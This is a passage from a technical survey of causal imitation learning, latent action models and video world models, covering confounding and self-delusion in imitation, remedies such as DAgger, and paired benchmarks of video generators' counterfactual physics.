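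The two failures can look alike, since both can make a model repeat itself. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* describes both in terms of hidden confounders; in the brake-light example, the confounder is the hazard that made the driver brake. But the driving network may rely on the light even when it has a clear view of the pedestrian, while the box-picking model lacks the information it needs to locate the prize, and no amount of recorded data or computing power can supply it.

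### When do the failures disappear?

Self-delusion disappears if the records include what the demonstrator knew and the model can see the same information when it acts. If a label on each box showed its contents, the model would learn to read the label. Its choice would then add no information beyond the label, so treating the choice as an observation would do no harm.

Clear feedback after an action can also correct the delusion. In the slot-machine example, the imitator treated its own choice as six-to-one evidence in favour of a machine, but winning nothing as only three-to-one evidence against it. If the best machine paid out 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, winning nothing would be 19-to-one evidence against the machine, and the imitator would soon abandon a bad one. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy and Choudhury (2022) found similar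 sharp transitions in a simple gambling task. Under some conditions, imitators trained only on recordings eventually matched the expert, while under others they kept repeating their past actions.

These conditions explain why the agents in Lampinen and colleagues' study could learn to experiment by imitation. In the five-variable task, the expert followed the same routine whatever the causal graph was, so only the results of its experiments gave information about the graph. An agent performing the same experiments therefore had no reason to treat its own choices as evidence about the graph. The expert's later choices did depend on the graph, but only through results that were also in the record.

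Causal confusion was less of a danger there too. The expert used its previous action to decide which variable to test next, so an agent that did the same was acting correctly.

The expert with the two boxes never had to find anything out, so its records contain no examples of doing so. One remedy is to choose demonstrators who know less. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, using people who remotely controlled a robot arm to fit pegs into holes. Some saw everything through the robot's cameras. Others saw images in which software masked the shape of the hole, so they had to try different positions and angles. In both cases, the robot learned from the unmasked images.

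| Peg shape | Demonstrators saw the hole | Software hid the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Square (in training) | 71% | 96% |
| Star (in training) | 67% | 96% |
| Plus (new) | 20% | 100% |
| Ellipse (new) | 17% | 96% |

The table shows how often the robot inserted the peg. Hiding information from the demonstrators helped only up to a point. When the researchers instead added random noise to the demonstrators' view, a moderate amount improved the robot's results on new shapes. With the most noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58 per cent of the time and the robot lost most of that gain.

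Blindfolded demonstrations are also longer, so the robot had more data to learn from. But in a maze game, doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps didn't produce the same benefit. Zisselman and colleagues attribute the improvement to behaviour that depends less on the particular task. They didn't test for self-delusion, and the robot could see the hole, so the results mainly support the idea that a model can learn something from demonstrators who have to search for the answer that it can't learn from those who already know it.

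Experiments in simulated driving test the effect of hidden knowledge more directly. The expert is usually a program that can access the simulator's full state, including cars and pedestrians that the student's cameras can't see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) restricted the expert to hazards within the student's view and made it more cautious where the student would be unsure of other vehicles' speeds. The same student design's score then rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on one of short routes. The expert drove no better than before, so the improvement came from demonstrations that the student could follow.

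### Corrections on the learner's own mistakes

If changing the demonstrations isn't possible, the learner can act and receive corrections. In DAgger, the best-known method, the learner controls the car or robot while an expert states what they would have done in each situation. The learner then trains on these answers as well as the original recordings. For the driving network, the new data would include cases where pedestrians are ahead, the brake light is off, and the expert says to brake, so the light would no longer reliably predict braking.

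Swamy and Choudhury proved that learners that train on the results of their own actions are better able to discover a demonstrator's hidden information as an episode goes on. In their simulated control tasks, these learners used the episode's history to identify the hidden conditions, while learners that had only recordings did worse with the history than without it.

Ortega and colleagues propose a similar procedure, counterfactual teaching, specifically to prevent self-delusion. With the slot machines, it would work like this:

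1. The model predicts which machine the expert would choose, then picks one at random according to that prediction.
2. The model's chosen machine pays out or doesn't.
3. The expert, who knows the best machine, reveals their own choice.
4. Training makes the expert's choice more likely in that situation, without penalising the model for what it picked.

Over many games, the model's picks provide information about the expert's answers only through the payouts. The model therefore learns to ignore the picks themselves and use the payouts, which amounts to treating its own actions as interventions.

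DAgger was designed to help a learner in situations the expert seldom encounters. A learner that could already predict the expert perfectly in every situation would gain little from it. But when the expert has hidden knowledge, even perfect prediction of the recorded actions leads to self-delusion, so the learner still needs the expert's corrections.

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available throughout training. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the expert opened box 2 in a recording and the model picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 that time. Ortega and colleagues described learning from such recordings alone as an open problem that would require assumptions about the confounder.

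A third approach is to find out which inputs the learner should use. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert with different combinations of its inputs hidden. They then let it act with various combinations and kept the inputs that led to high scores. In the brake-light example, this method would keep the road and discard the light, because versions that relied on the light would crash.

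On the two control tasks, this method recovered most of the lost performance after tens of trial runs. A rival method that learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 runs on one of them. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert about situations in which the different versions disagreed. That took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But questions to the expert didn't help in the Atari games, where only trial runs worked.

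Trial runs are harmless in a video game, but on a real road they would mean letting some versions of the model fail to brake. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate things, such as the light and the pedestrian. For the games, the researchers first had to train another network to extract such inputs from the pixels.

### The same faults in newer robots

Recent robot policies still do worse with some kinds of extra information. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) compared policies given camera images and the robot's own position with policies given only the images. Removing the position raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent when the height of the task changed, and from 6 to 64 per cent when its horizontal position changed. The policies given the robot's position had relied on it to reproduce the training movements. They could do without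 it because the cameras' wide view covered everything relevant to the task.

Removing an input isn't always possible. In a test from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf in one of two directions, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with a horizontal pull. The robot often relied on the background, pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall, so it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Identifying the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

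Memory is the hardest input to give up, since a robot searching drawers needs to know which ones it has opened. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identified copying the previous action as a common form of causal confusion and offered a remedy that used only recordings. Newer policies may have the opposite problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a policy's previous action predicted its next one. The link was stronger in older policies than in the expert's behaviour, but much weaker in diffusion policies, a common modern type. Training diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones roughly tripled their success rate.

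But training a policy to track the expert's past actions doesn't guarantee that it can track its own. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires keeping count of the buttons already pressed. When they also trained the network to output this count, the count became more accurate on new recordings of the expert. On the robot's own attempts, however, the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent.

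Sobol Mark and colleagues blame the narrow range of histories in the recordings. For instance, elapsed time might indicate an expert's progress through a task, but not that of a robot that keeps missing buttons. They found that the method of Torne and colleagues helped only on some tasks. Their solution reduces the history to a few key moments, such as each button press, so that the robot's clumsy attempts look more like the expert's smooth ones. On real robots, this gave a success rate 70 per cent higher than the best alternative, without new demonstrations. However, someone has to specify what counts as a key moment for each task.

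World action models can pick up irrelevant details for another reason. They predict the whole coming scene along with the robot's next action, so they must represent the tablecloth as well as the block that the robot should lift. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model can match the demonstrations while basing its actions partly on the tablecloth. It also proves that, under certain conditions, limiting the number of variables that affect each action separates the relevant ones from the rest, without any interventions. The paper's method improved overall success in simulation and on a real robot arm.

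The proof assumes, however, that every combination of the underlying variables can occur in the demonstrations. For the driving network, these would include a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. If this combination is very rare, a preference for few variables could favour the brake light, because it is a single variable and predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time.

Robot world models also make an error much like the one with the two boxes. Competent demonstrators mostly attempt things that work, so in the data an attempt is evidence of success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that showed a robot lifting a milk carton cleanly when the real attempt had failed. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot world model after further training on its usual data. The model predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 action sequences that failed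 when a simulated robot carried them out. The paper points out that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit the data without learning how another action would have turned out.

To supply the missing comparisons, the researchers altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions. After training on the results, the model predicted success for 30 per cent of the failing sequences. This was partly because it predicted failure more often in general, including for 38 per cent of the successful sequences, up from 31 per cent. But it also became better at telling the two apart, which it had previously done no better than chance. In tests on a real robot arm, the number of failures it wrongly predicted would succeed fell from 27 of 30 to 10.

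Xu and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of ordinary failures, collected by letting a robot policy attempt the tasks, but it distinguished successful actions from failing ones less clearly. The average gap between its predictions for the two was 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the model trained on altered demonstrations. The altered demonstrations began from the same situation as a success and changed only the action, much like a controlled experiment.

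A robot can also check its predictions while it works. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, added a component that compares a world action model's predictions with what the cameras then show, and makes the robot replan when the two differ. Across six real tasks, this raised average success by about 9 per cent and cut planning steps by 74 per cent. The check needs no expert or extra trial runs, but it can catch a false prediction only after the robot has begun to act on it.

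## Can effects be learned from video that does not record the actions?

A robot's log includes the commands sent to its motors, but a film of someone cooking has no record of that kind. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* illustrates the problem with a video of a television that changes channel from time to time. The video looks the same whether the set is faulty or someone off camera is using a remote control.

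To learn what the remote does, one needs to know how often the channel changes after a press and how often it changes without one. The video shows only a mixture of the two:

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ_a p(o′ | o, a) π_e(a | o)

Here o is the current frame, o′ is the next one and e is the person acting. The term π_e(a | o) is how often that person takes action a in that situation, and p(o′ | o, a) is how likely each next frame is after that action. With enough video of a known person, a learner can estimate the left side, but it does not observe either term on the right.

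Suppose the channel changes in 30 per cent of minutes. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Viewer presses | Channel changes after a press | Channel changes without a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty set, nobody pressing | 0% | unknown | 30% |
| Working set and remote | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Faulty set and unreliable remote | 50% | 50% | 10% |

More footage would not help, as in the earlier example of the two lamps. The observer of the lamps at least had a record of both variables, but the video here leaves out the actions.

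### Comparing viewers

Suppose two viewers, Cara and Dan, have identical televisions. Cara's changes channel in 10 per cent of minutes and Dan's in 50 per cent. If the viewers differ only in how they use the remote, at least one of them must be pressing it, and pressing it must affect whether the channel changes.

This conclusion depends on the same kind of exclusion assumption as an instrumental variable does. Here, the assumption is that who is watching affects the channel only through what that person does. It would fail if Dan's TV were older and changed channels by itself more often.

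Even when the assumption holds, the two rates do not determine how well the remote works:

| Channel changes without a press | Channel changes after a press | Cara presses | Dan presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

If a press makes a change more likely, the rate without a press must be between 0 and 10 per cent, and the rate with a press between 50 and 100 per cent. So pressing adds at least 40 percentage points, and possibly as many as 100. More varied viewers would narrow these ranges. For example, if a third viewer's set changed in 95 per cent of minutes, the rate with a press would have to be at least 95 per cent.

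The paper's minimum-volume criterion selects the remaining explanation in which the actions' effects differ least. With two actions, the "volume" depends only on the gap between the two rates, so the criterion selects the last row of the table. That row is correct only if Cara never presses and Dan always does. If the remote works perfectly and Cara presses 10 per cent of the time and Dan 50 per cent, the criterion gives the wrong answer, and nothing in the video reveals the mistake.

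The paper therefore adds a diversity condition, which requires people's habits to be "sufficiently scattered". With two possible actions, this means that someone always presses and someone never does. With three, such as channel up, channel down and nothing, nobody has to stick to a single action, but for each action there must be some viewers who never take it. Six viewers would be enough if each took a main action three quarters of the time and a second action the other quarter, and no two viewers had the same main and second actions.

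The paper proves that, under these conditions, the video determines both the effects of the actions and each person's habits, provided that the number of actions is known and their effects differ enough to be told apart. The actions are still unnamed, but if their effects vary smoothly across a connected range of situations, a few labelled examples are enough to name them in every situation.

These conditions are strict for ordinary video. The diversity has to exist in every situation, but nearly everyone reacts to a pan boiling over the same way. People who upload videos also have different kitchens, tools and cameras, and any difference that affects the outcome but isn't visible in the current frame would violate the exclusion assumption.

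### Labelling video with an inverse model

A more practical approach is to record the actions in a small sample of video and use that sample to train an inverse model, which predicts each action from the frames before and after it. The model can then infer the actions in the rest of the video.

The best-known early example is *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid people to play the video game Minecraft while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. An inverse model trained on 1,962 hours of this play identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy and accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movements. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, then trained another network to imitate the labelled play.

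The inverse model's task is easier than the imitator's. The inverse model is given the later frames, so if the view swings left, it can infer that the player probably moved the mouse left. An imitator is given only the past frames, so it has to predict what the player will decide to do. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitator trained on the same recordings.

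It also needed far fewer labels than they had collected. When they varied the number of labelled hours, the imitator's ability to craft items stopped improving at around 100 hours. They estimated that the recordings needed would cost about $2,000.

The imitator learned to chop down trees and make planks from the wood. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training, including trial and error in the game, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute attempts. A network trained from scratch never came close to making one.

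Minecraft suits this method because everyone uses the same controls and most actions have an immediate visible effect. When someone is filmed in a kitchen, there are no keypresses to record. An inverse model can also recover only what people did, not why they did it, so even perfect labels in the earlier lever example would leave out the hidden lamp.

### Latent actions

Latent action models try to do without labels while they learn what the actions are. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced a version called LAPO, which trains two networks together:

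1. The inverse network looks at the current and next frames and produces a short code, the latent action.
2. The forward network receives the current frame and the code, and predicts the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in that prediction.

The code has to be short because, if it could hold a whole frame, the inverse network could copy the next frame into it and the forward network could copy it out. The prediction would be perfect, but the code would have nothing to do with actions. LAPO prevents this with a bottleneck, which replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry from a limited list. The code then has room for little more than what changed between frames. In a simple game, the most compact description of that change is usually the button the player pressed.

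Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on recordings of expert play in 16 games. In many of them, the codes formed clusters that matched the real buttons, although training used no button labels. They then trained a network to imitate the experts' codes, and a small decoder to translate the codes into buttons, using fewer than 256 labelled moves for the decoder. The resulting player did as well as one that practised from scratch for 4 million steps.

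The clusters were more fragmented in games that showed only part of the level. When a character moves, new scenery comes into view, and the forward network can't draw it unless the code describes it. The code for "move right" therefore also contains information about what was off-screen.

Genie, another early latent action model, was trained on video games. According to *VideoWorld* (2025), it predicts the next frame from latent actions and a compressed form of the video. A person can control what the model generates by choosing the latent actions.

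### When do the codes match real actions?

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves that a method much like LAPO can recover the true actions even without comparing demonstrators. The proof assumes that the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame, so any variation in what follows the same frame must come from the actor. This doesn't contradict the television example, because a television that sometimes changes channel by itself violates that assumption.

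The proof also needs these conditions:

- Small differences in the current frame make only small differences to an action's effect.
- Different actions always have different visible effects.
- The situations in which the demonstrator takes a given action are connected, with no gap between them. Otherwise the same code could mean "left" in one room and "right" in another.
- For any two actions, there are situations in which the demonstrator might take either.
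- There are at least as many codes as actions.

Actions are also harder to infer from video when the demonstrator is very consistent. If a cook always stirs when the soup bubbles, the forward network can predict the moving spoon from the bubbles alone, so the code doesn't have to include information about stirring. In simulations, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found that the codes contained less information about the action as the demonstrator became more predictable (*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*). They recommend using more exploratory recordings, because expert demonstrations may not be enough.

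### What else gets into the code?

Zhang and colleagues also analysed a simplified latent action model with only linear relationships. They proved that, if the changes between frames are unrelated to the current frame, the model does the same thing as principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. It therefore encodes the largest changes first, whatever caused them.

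Suppose camera shake accounts for 90 units of squared error between frames and a moving hand for 10, and the code has room for only one of them. Encoding the shake leaves an error of 10, while encoding the hand leaves 90, so training will produce a code for the shake. A tighter bottleneck makes this worse, because the code loses the hand first.

In their simulations, the code captured the actor's changes first when other agents caused changes half as large. When the other agents' changes were twice as large as the actor's, the code captured those first, and no code length excluded them. Random noise spread evenly across the image did little harm.

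In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether the code also contains information about appearance. They used LAPA, a latent action model for robots, and pairs of videos in which two different-looking robots made the same movement. They gave the inverse network the current frame from one video and the next frame from the other, then used the forward network to predict the next frame of the first video. If the code described only the movement, the prediction would show the first robot in its new position.

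Instead, the prediction looked like the second robot, because the code had carried that robot's appearance along with its movement. Measured against the first robot's next frame, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than ordinary predictions, which corresponds to roughly five times the squared error. It was only 1.9 decibels worse when measured against the second robot's next frame.

Lee and colleagues proved that the linear version can't avoid encoding background changes if they are unpredictable. The forward network gets information about the new background only through the code, so leaving it out would make the prediction worse. The amount of interference depends on how often the background changes and how much each change alters the images or the features extracted from them. Replacing raw pixels with features from a network such as DINOv2, which tends to pick out objects, can therefore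 help. The proof assumes that the actor's choices don't depend on the background, which would not be true of someone stepping aside for a passer-by.

The code can mix an action with its result even when nothing in the background moves. In the earlier example, the boxes look identical, but half are heavy and a gentle push moves only the light ones. The current frame doesn't show whether a box is heavy, so the model can predict the next frame accurately only if the code includes whether the box slid. The same push then gets two codes, roughly "push and the box slides" and "push and the box stays". A robot planning with this model could select the first code and predict that the box will slide every time. But both codes translate into the same gentle push, so the box would slide only half the time.

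This problem is separate from confounding, because it would happen even if the demonstrator had pushed boxes at random. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes latent actions as representing what an agent can make happen. That is the goal, but training to predict the next frame favours encoding any information that improves the prediction, including chance outcomes.

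### Using labels earlier

Most latent action methods learn the codes first and use action labels only afterwards, to translate the codes into real controls. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, showed that this can waste the labels. They recorded 5,000 episodes of each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, with moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changes in the bodies' colour.

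LAPO did poorly on this footage. With the same few labels, even behavioural cloning without the unlabelled video did better. The researchers then made several changes to LAPO, such as removing the list of permitted codes, making the codes much longer and predicting image features instead of pixels. A linear model could then predict the true actions from the codes eight times as accurately, but agents trained on those codes performed only about twice as well.

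The longer codes explain much of this difference. With 8,192 numbers, each code probably contained the real action, but it also contained the background video. An agent that imitates such codes has to learn to predict both.

Nikulin and colleagues then used the same labels while the model was still learning the codes, by also training it to predict the true action from the code. With labels for about 2.5 per cent of the data, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average. The agents reached 44 per cent of the score that behavioural cloning achieved with every action labelled. The labels also made shorter codes practical. Cutting the codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16 per cent when the model learned them with labels, and by 63 per cent when it learned them without.

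In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulation, labelling 1 per cent of the data was enough to make the model encode the action instead of stronger noise. This figure is less useful than the 2.5 per cent figure for planning a real project, because real images don't combine actions and noise by simple addition.

Training on the unlabelled video still helped when Nikulin and colleagues introduced new backgrounds. The model trained on both kinds of data predicted actions better than an inverse model trained on the labelled part alone. But agents trained on three bodies and then given labels for a fourth did no better than agents trained from scratch to copy those labelled actions.

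Lee and colleagues examined two remedies that need fewer action labels or none:

- **Paired footage.** The model infers the code from one video and uses it to predict the next frame of another video of the same movement, filmed from a different angle or against a different background. Only information common to both videos helps. This should remove the shake of a single camera, but a passer-by visible in both videos could still get into the code.
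- **Optical flow.** Existing software estimates how each part of the picture moves, and the model learns to predict this as well as the next frame. Changes in colour and texture then matter less. Camera movement also produces flow, however, so this seems less suited to shaky footage.

In the linear setting, both approaches provably favour codes that stay the same when the background changes. In a small grid world with flickering pixels, the ordinary model's codes captured more of the flicker as it became stronger, while adding either paired footage or true action labels kept the codes stable. Similar remedies improved control in simulations with distracting backgrounds and reduced leakage in real robot footage.

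### Learning from uncurated video

Most of these experiments used games or robots, where it is fairly clear who is acting. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on a large collection of YouTube videos and compared three ways to limit the code. The first allowed only a list of discrete codes, as in LAPO. The second made codes sparse by penalising them for using many large values. The third added random noise, which removed fine details.

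The table shows results on videos of human activities for the least restricted version of each. The numbers measure how different the predicted frames look from the real ones, so lower is better.

| Type of code | Normal video | After a scene cut | Before transfer test | After transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Noisy | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Discrete | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

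For the scene-cut column, the researchers joined the end of one video to the start of another. If the code could hold the whole next frame, the model would have predicted the new scene as well as any other frame, but the error more than doubled. This is consistent with the leak that Lee and colleagues found, because a code may be too small to store an entire new scene and still have room for the appearance of a robot arm. The two studies also used different models, and Garrido and colleagues predicted image features, while LAPA predicts pixels.

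In the transfer test, the model inferred codes from one video and applied them to a second. It then inferred codes from the result and applied them to the first video. Predictions from the discrete codes lost the least accuracy, but those codes had captured less to begin with. The sparse and noisy codes gave better predictions after the transfer than the discrete codes had given before it.

Discrete codes may suit games better because a game has a small number of buttons. Schmidt and Jiang found that discrete codes helped in such games, while Nikulin and colleagues found that they hurt, even with a still background, when simulated bodies moved their joints by continuous amounts.

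The sparse and noisy codes could describe a person walking into a room, which the discrete codes turned into a vague blob. The researchers call this an action, but it is one for the person walking, not for the person holding the camera or a robot watching the room. If camera operators tend to pan just before someone comes in, the model could also learn to expect someone to enter after the code for a pan.

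The codes also described movement by its position in the picture instead of by who was moving. When the researchers applied the code for a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and went left. In a video of two people, only the one nearest to the original walker's position moved. A code like this transfers easily between objects, but it doesn't capture whether a ball can change direction by itself.

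To use the model for robots, Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to translate real controls into codes, using labelled recordings of a robot arm and of a moving vehicle. The network also needed the current view, because the same arm movement looks different from another camera position. Without the view, it converged on a code that produced no movement.

With the translation, the model could plan how to move a robot arm to a target position about as accurately as a similar model trained on robot actions from the start, though less accurately than the best specialised model. Longer training improved the planning, but adding more video made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that moving an arm or steering a vehicle may be too simple to reveal improvements in the codes.

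## Do video models predict what would happen under a different action?

If a world model takes actions as input, whether as robot commands, latent codes or sentences, a user can enter an action nobody took and generate a video of the predicted result. The video may look convincing even if it gets the action's effects wrong.

Suppose a model receives a picture of a car approaching a crossing and an instruction to brake either gently or hard. The car should cross the line if it brakes gently and stop in time if it brakes hard. A model that ignores the adverb and always shows the car stopping in time will get half of its videos right, but it will never get both the gentle and the hard version right. A model that picks between the two endings at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

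Tests that score one video at a time can reward a model for showing very little. *PhyRubric* (2026) found that generators often leave out the event in the prompt, and a video that omits the event can't get its physics wrong. The omission rate was 20 to 44.5 per cent for open models, but 5.7 per cent for the commercial generator Seedance 2.5 and 8.6 per cent for another, Veo 3.1. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared videos from ten generators with a simulator's footage of the same scenes. Repeating the first frame matched the footage better than any generator did, on two standard measures of image similarity and on the positions of objects.

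Video generators also do better on appearance than on physics. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 for showing the right objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics.

A proper test compares two videos that start from the same state and differ in one action or physical condition. The videos should differ wherever that change has an effect and match everywhere else.

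*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) tests models that answer questions about existing videos. Each of its 55,000 questions has a partner with a very similar video, the same wording and the opposite answer, and a model scores only if it gets both right. People scored 92.9 per cent and the best open model of the time scored 40.2 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent. Most of the more recent models tested in *Principia* (2026) did little better than chance at telling physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones, and the best was right 67 per cent of the time.

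### One frame and two prompts

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 319 paired tests for video generators. Each test starts from a real frame, taken just before an action in a recording of a car or a robot arm. Two prompts describe the same camera and scene but differ in one physical variable. In one test, a van is driving alongside the camera car, which either accelerates or brakes hard. The prompts don't state which vehicle ends up ahead, so the generator can't copy the answer from the text.

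The tests cover six variables. The last column shows how often the two videos ended in the correct difference.

| Variable | Example of a change | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Accelerating gently or as hard as possible | 40.4% |
| Spatial alignment | Reaching for an object accurately or slightly to one side | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | Gripping a rigid block or a sponge | 23.9% |
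| Obstacles | A clear path or a cone in the way | 15.5% |
| Timing | Closing the gripper before or after reaching the object | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | Braking on dry asphalt or on ice | 14.2% |

Outcome is one of four pass-or-fail checks on each pair. The others are adherence (the two actions visibly differ as the prompts require), physics (the videos match before the change and then diverge in line with physical laws) and environment (the backgrounds match). Cai and colleagues also scored each video individually on every check except outcome. The judge was another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with human labels 82 per cent of the time, while humans agreed with each other 84 per cent of the time.

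| Generator | Videos scored separately | Pairs, average of four checks | Pairs, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
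| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

None of the nine generators scored above 52 per cent on pairs, and the four open ones averaged 28 per cent. That average is only three points above what a generator would score by producing the same flawless video twice, since it would pass the environment check and fail the other three, for a score of 25 per cent.

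A generator will score lower on pairs than on single videos, because both videos in a pair must pass. HunyuanVideo passed the physics check on 64 per cent of single videos, so if its failures were independent, both videos would pass in about 41 per cent of pairs. Its paired physics score was only 12 per cent, but the paired check also requires the two videos to diverge correctly.

In most failures, at least one of the two videos had a visible fault of its own, such as not showing the requested action. In other failures, both videos looked right separately but didn't reflect the change in action. Of the 314 cases where both videos passed every separate check, 8.3 per cent still had the wrong outcome.

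Generators did best when the change had an obvious visual effect. They got the outcome right 75 per cent of the time in one task involving force, but only 7 per cent of the time when an object's mass changed, which the first frame can't show. Cai and colleagues conclude that generators respond more to visual cues than to hidden physical properties. Subtle differences may also be harder for the judge to detect, which would exaggerate this pattern.

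Even the best generators were right on at most 26 per cent of the outcomes that depended on timing. In one example, a car had to accelerate either before or after the car in front sped up. Both videos showed it accelerating, but the final gap between the cars was almost the same.

### Tests with a simulated answer

A simulator can rerun a scene with one thing changed, so it can provide the correct video for both scenes in a pair. In each of the 51 pairs in *PhysResponse*, the two scenes fall on either side of a threshold where the outcome changes. In one pair, a book slides towards a can, but only the faster book knocks it onto a shelf.

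The best generator got the outcome right in both videos 42 per cent of the time, but its prompts described what should happen. Without those descriptions, no generator exceeded 12 per cent. Tossing a coin for each video would get both right about 25 per cent of the time, so the generators probably tended to show the same ending in both videos.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also estimated the gravity in each video by finding the simulator setting that best reproduced the motion. One generator, given the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², stronger than Earth's gravity. Within scenes, the correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten generators. The same method gave a correlation of 0.77 for the simulator's own videos. A correct outcome was also weak evidence of correct physics. Of the 2,385 results scored on both outcome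 and gravity, 929 had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity.

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine open video generators could follow a change through a chain reaction. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Every generator scored poorly on making motion appear or disappear where it should, and the highest scores for keeping unaffected motion the same were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical despite an important change, while others differed in the wrong way.

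These scores reflect basic video generation ability as well as causal understanding. When the researchers examined 90 videos, 84 per cent of the first errors were more basic than causal mistakes, such as an object changing its identity or the expected event never happening. A generator that can't keep a row of dominoes intact will fail a test of what happens when one is missing, even if it has learned how dominoes knock each other over.

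### The effect of an action and the history of an episode

Most of these tests concern interventions, although researchers often call all such predictions counterfactual. A true counterfactual also takes into account what actually happened after the starting scene.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording in which a red car emerges from a side street. If the driver had accelerated, the red car should still have emerged, but nothing in the earlier frames reveals that it is coming. A driving model that receives only those frames and the new action therefore has no basis for predicting it.

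In symbols, let H be the recording up to the moment of the new action a′, F⁺ the frames recorded after that moment, and Y the resulting video:

- Prediction from the action: P(Y | H, a′)
- Counterfactual for this episode: P(Y under a′ | H, F⁺)

As with robot logs, the first expression equals the interventional prediction only if the choice of action carries no information about the world beyond what is in H. Even then, the expression leaves out F⁺, and therefore the red car.

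Zhang and colleagues ran the same simulated traffic under both actions to get the correct answer, which two driving models failed to match. The researchers then projected the recorded frames into the new camera position and had each model fill in only what the recording hadn't shown. This recovered much of the missing event without further training. The method works only over short periods because it assumes that other drivers don't react to the change.

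### Moving a patch of a picture

Some researchers try to get interventional predictions from a model trained only on passively observed video. In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues train a predictor on pairs of frames. It is given the whole first frame but only a tenth of the second, in scattered patches, and fills in the rest, which requires it to infer from a few patches how things moved.

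A user can then invent a movement:

1. Take a single picture as the first frame.
2. Copy one patch of an object into an otherwise blank second frame, slightly to the right of where it was.
3. Let the predictor complete the second frame. Typically the whole object moves right.
4. Compare the two frames. Whatever moved with the patch probably belongs to the same object.

Copying a patch to its original position instead holds that object still. To track motion between two real frames, the user similarly makes a slight change to one pixel in the first frame and finds where the prediction for the second frame changes most. Using features and structures obtained this way, the method set a record on Physion, a simulated test of physical prediction.

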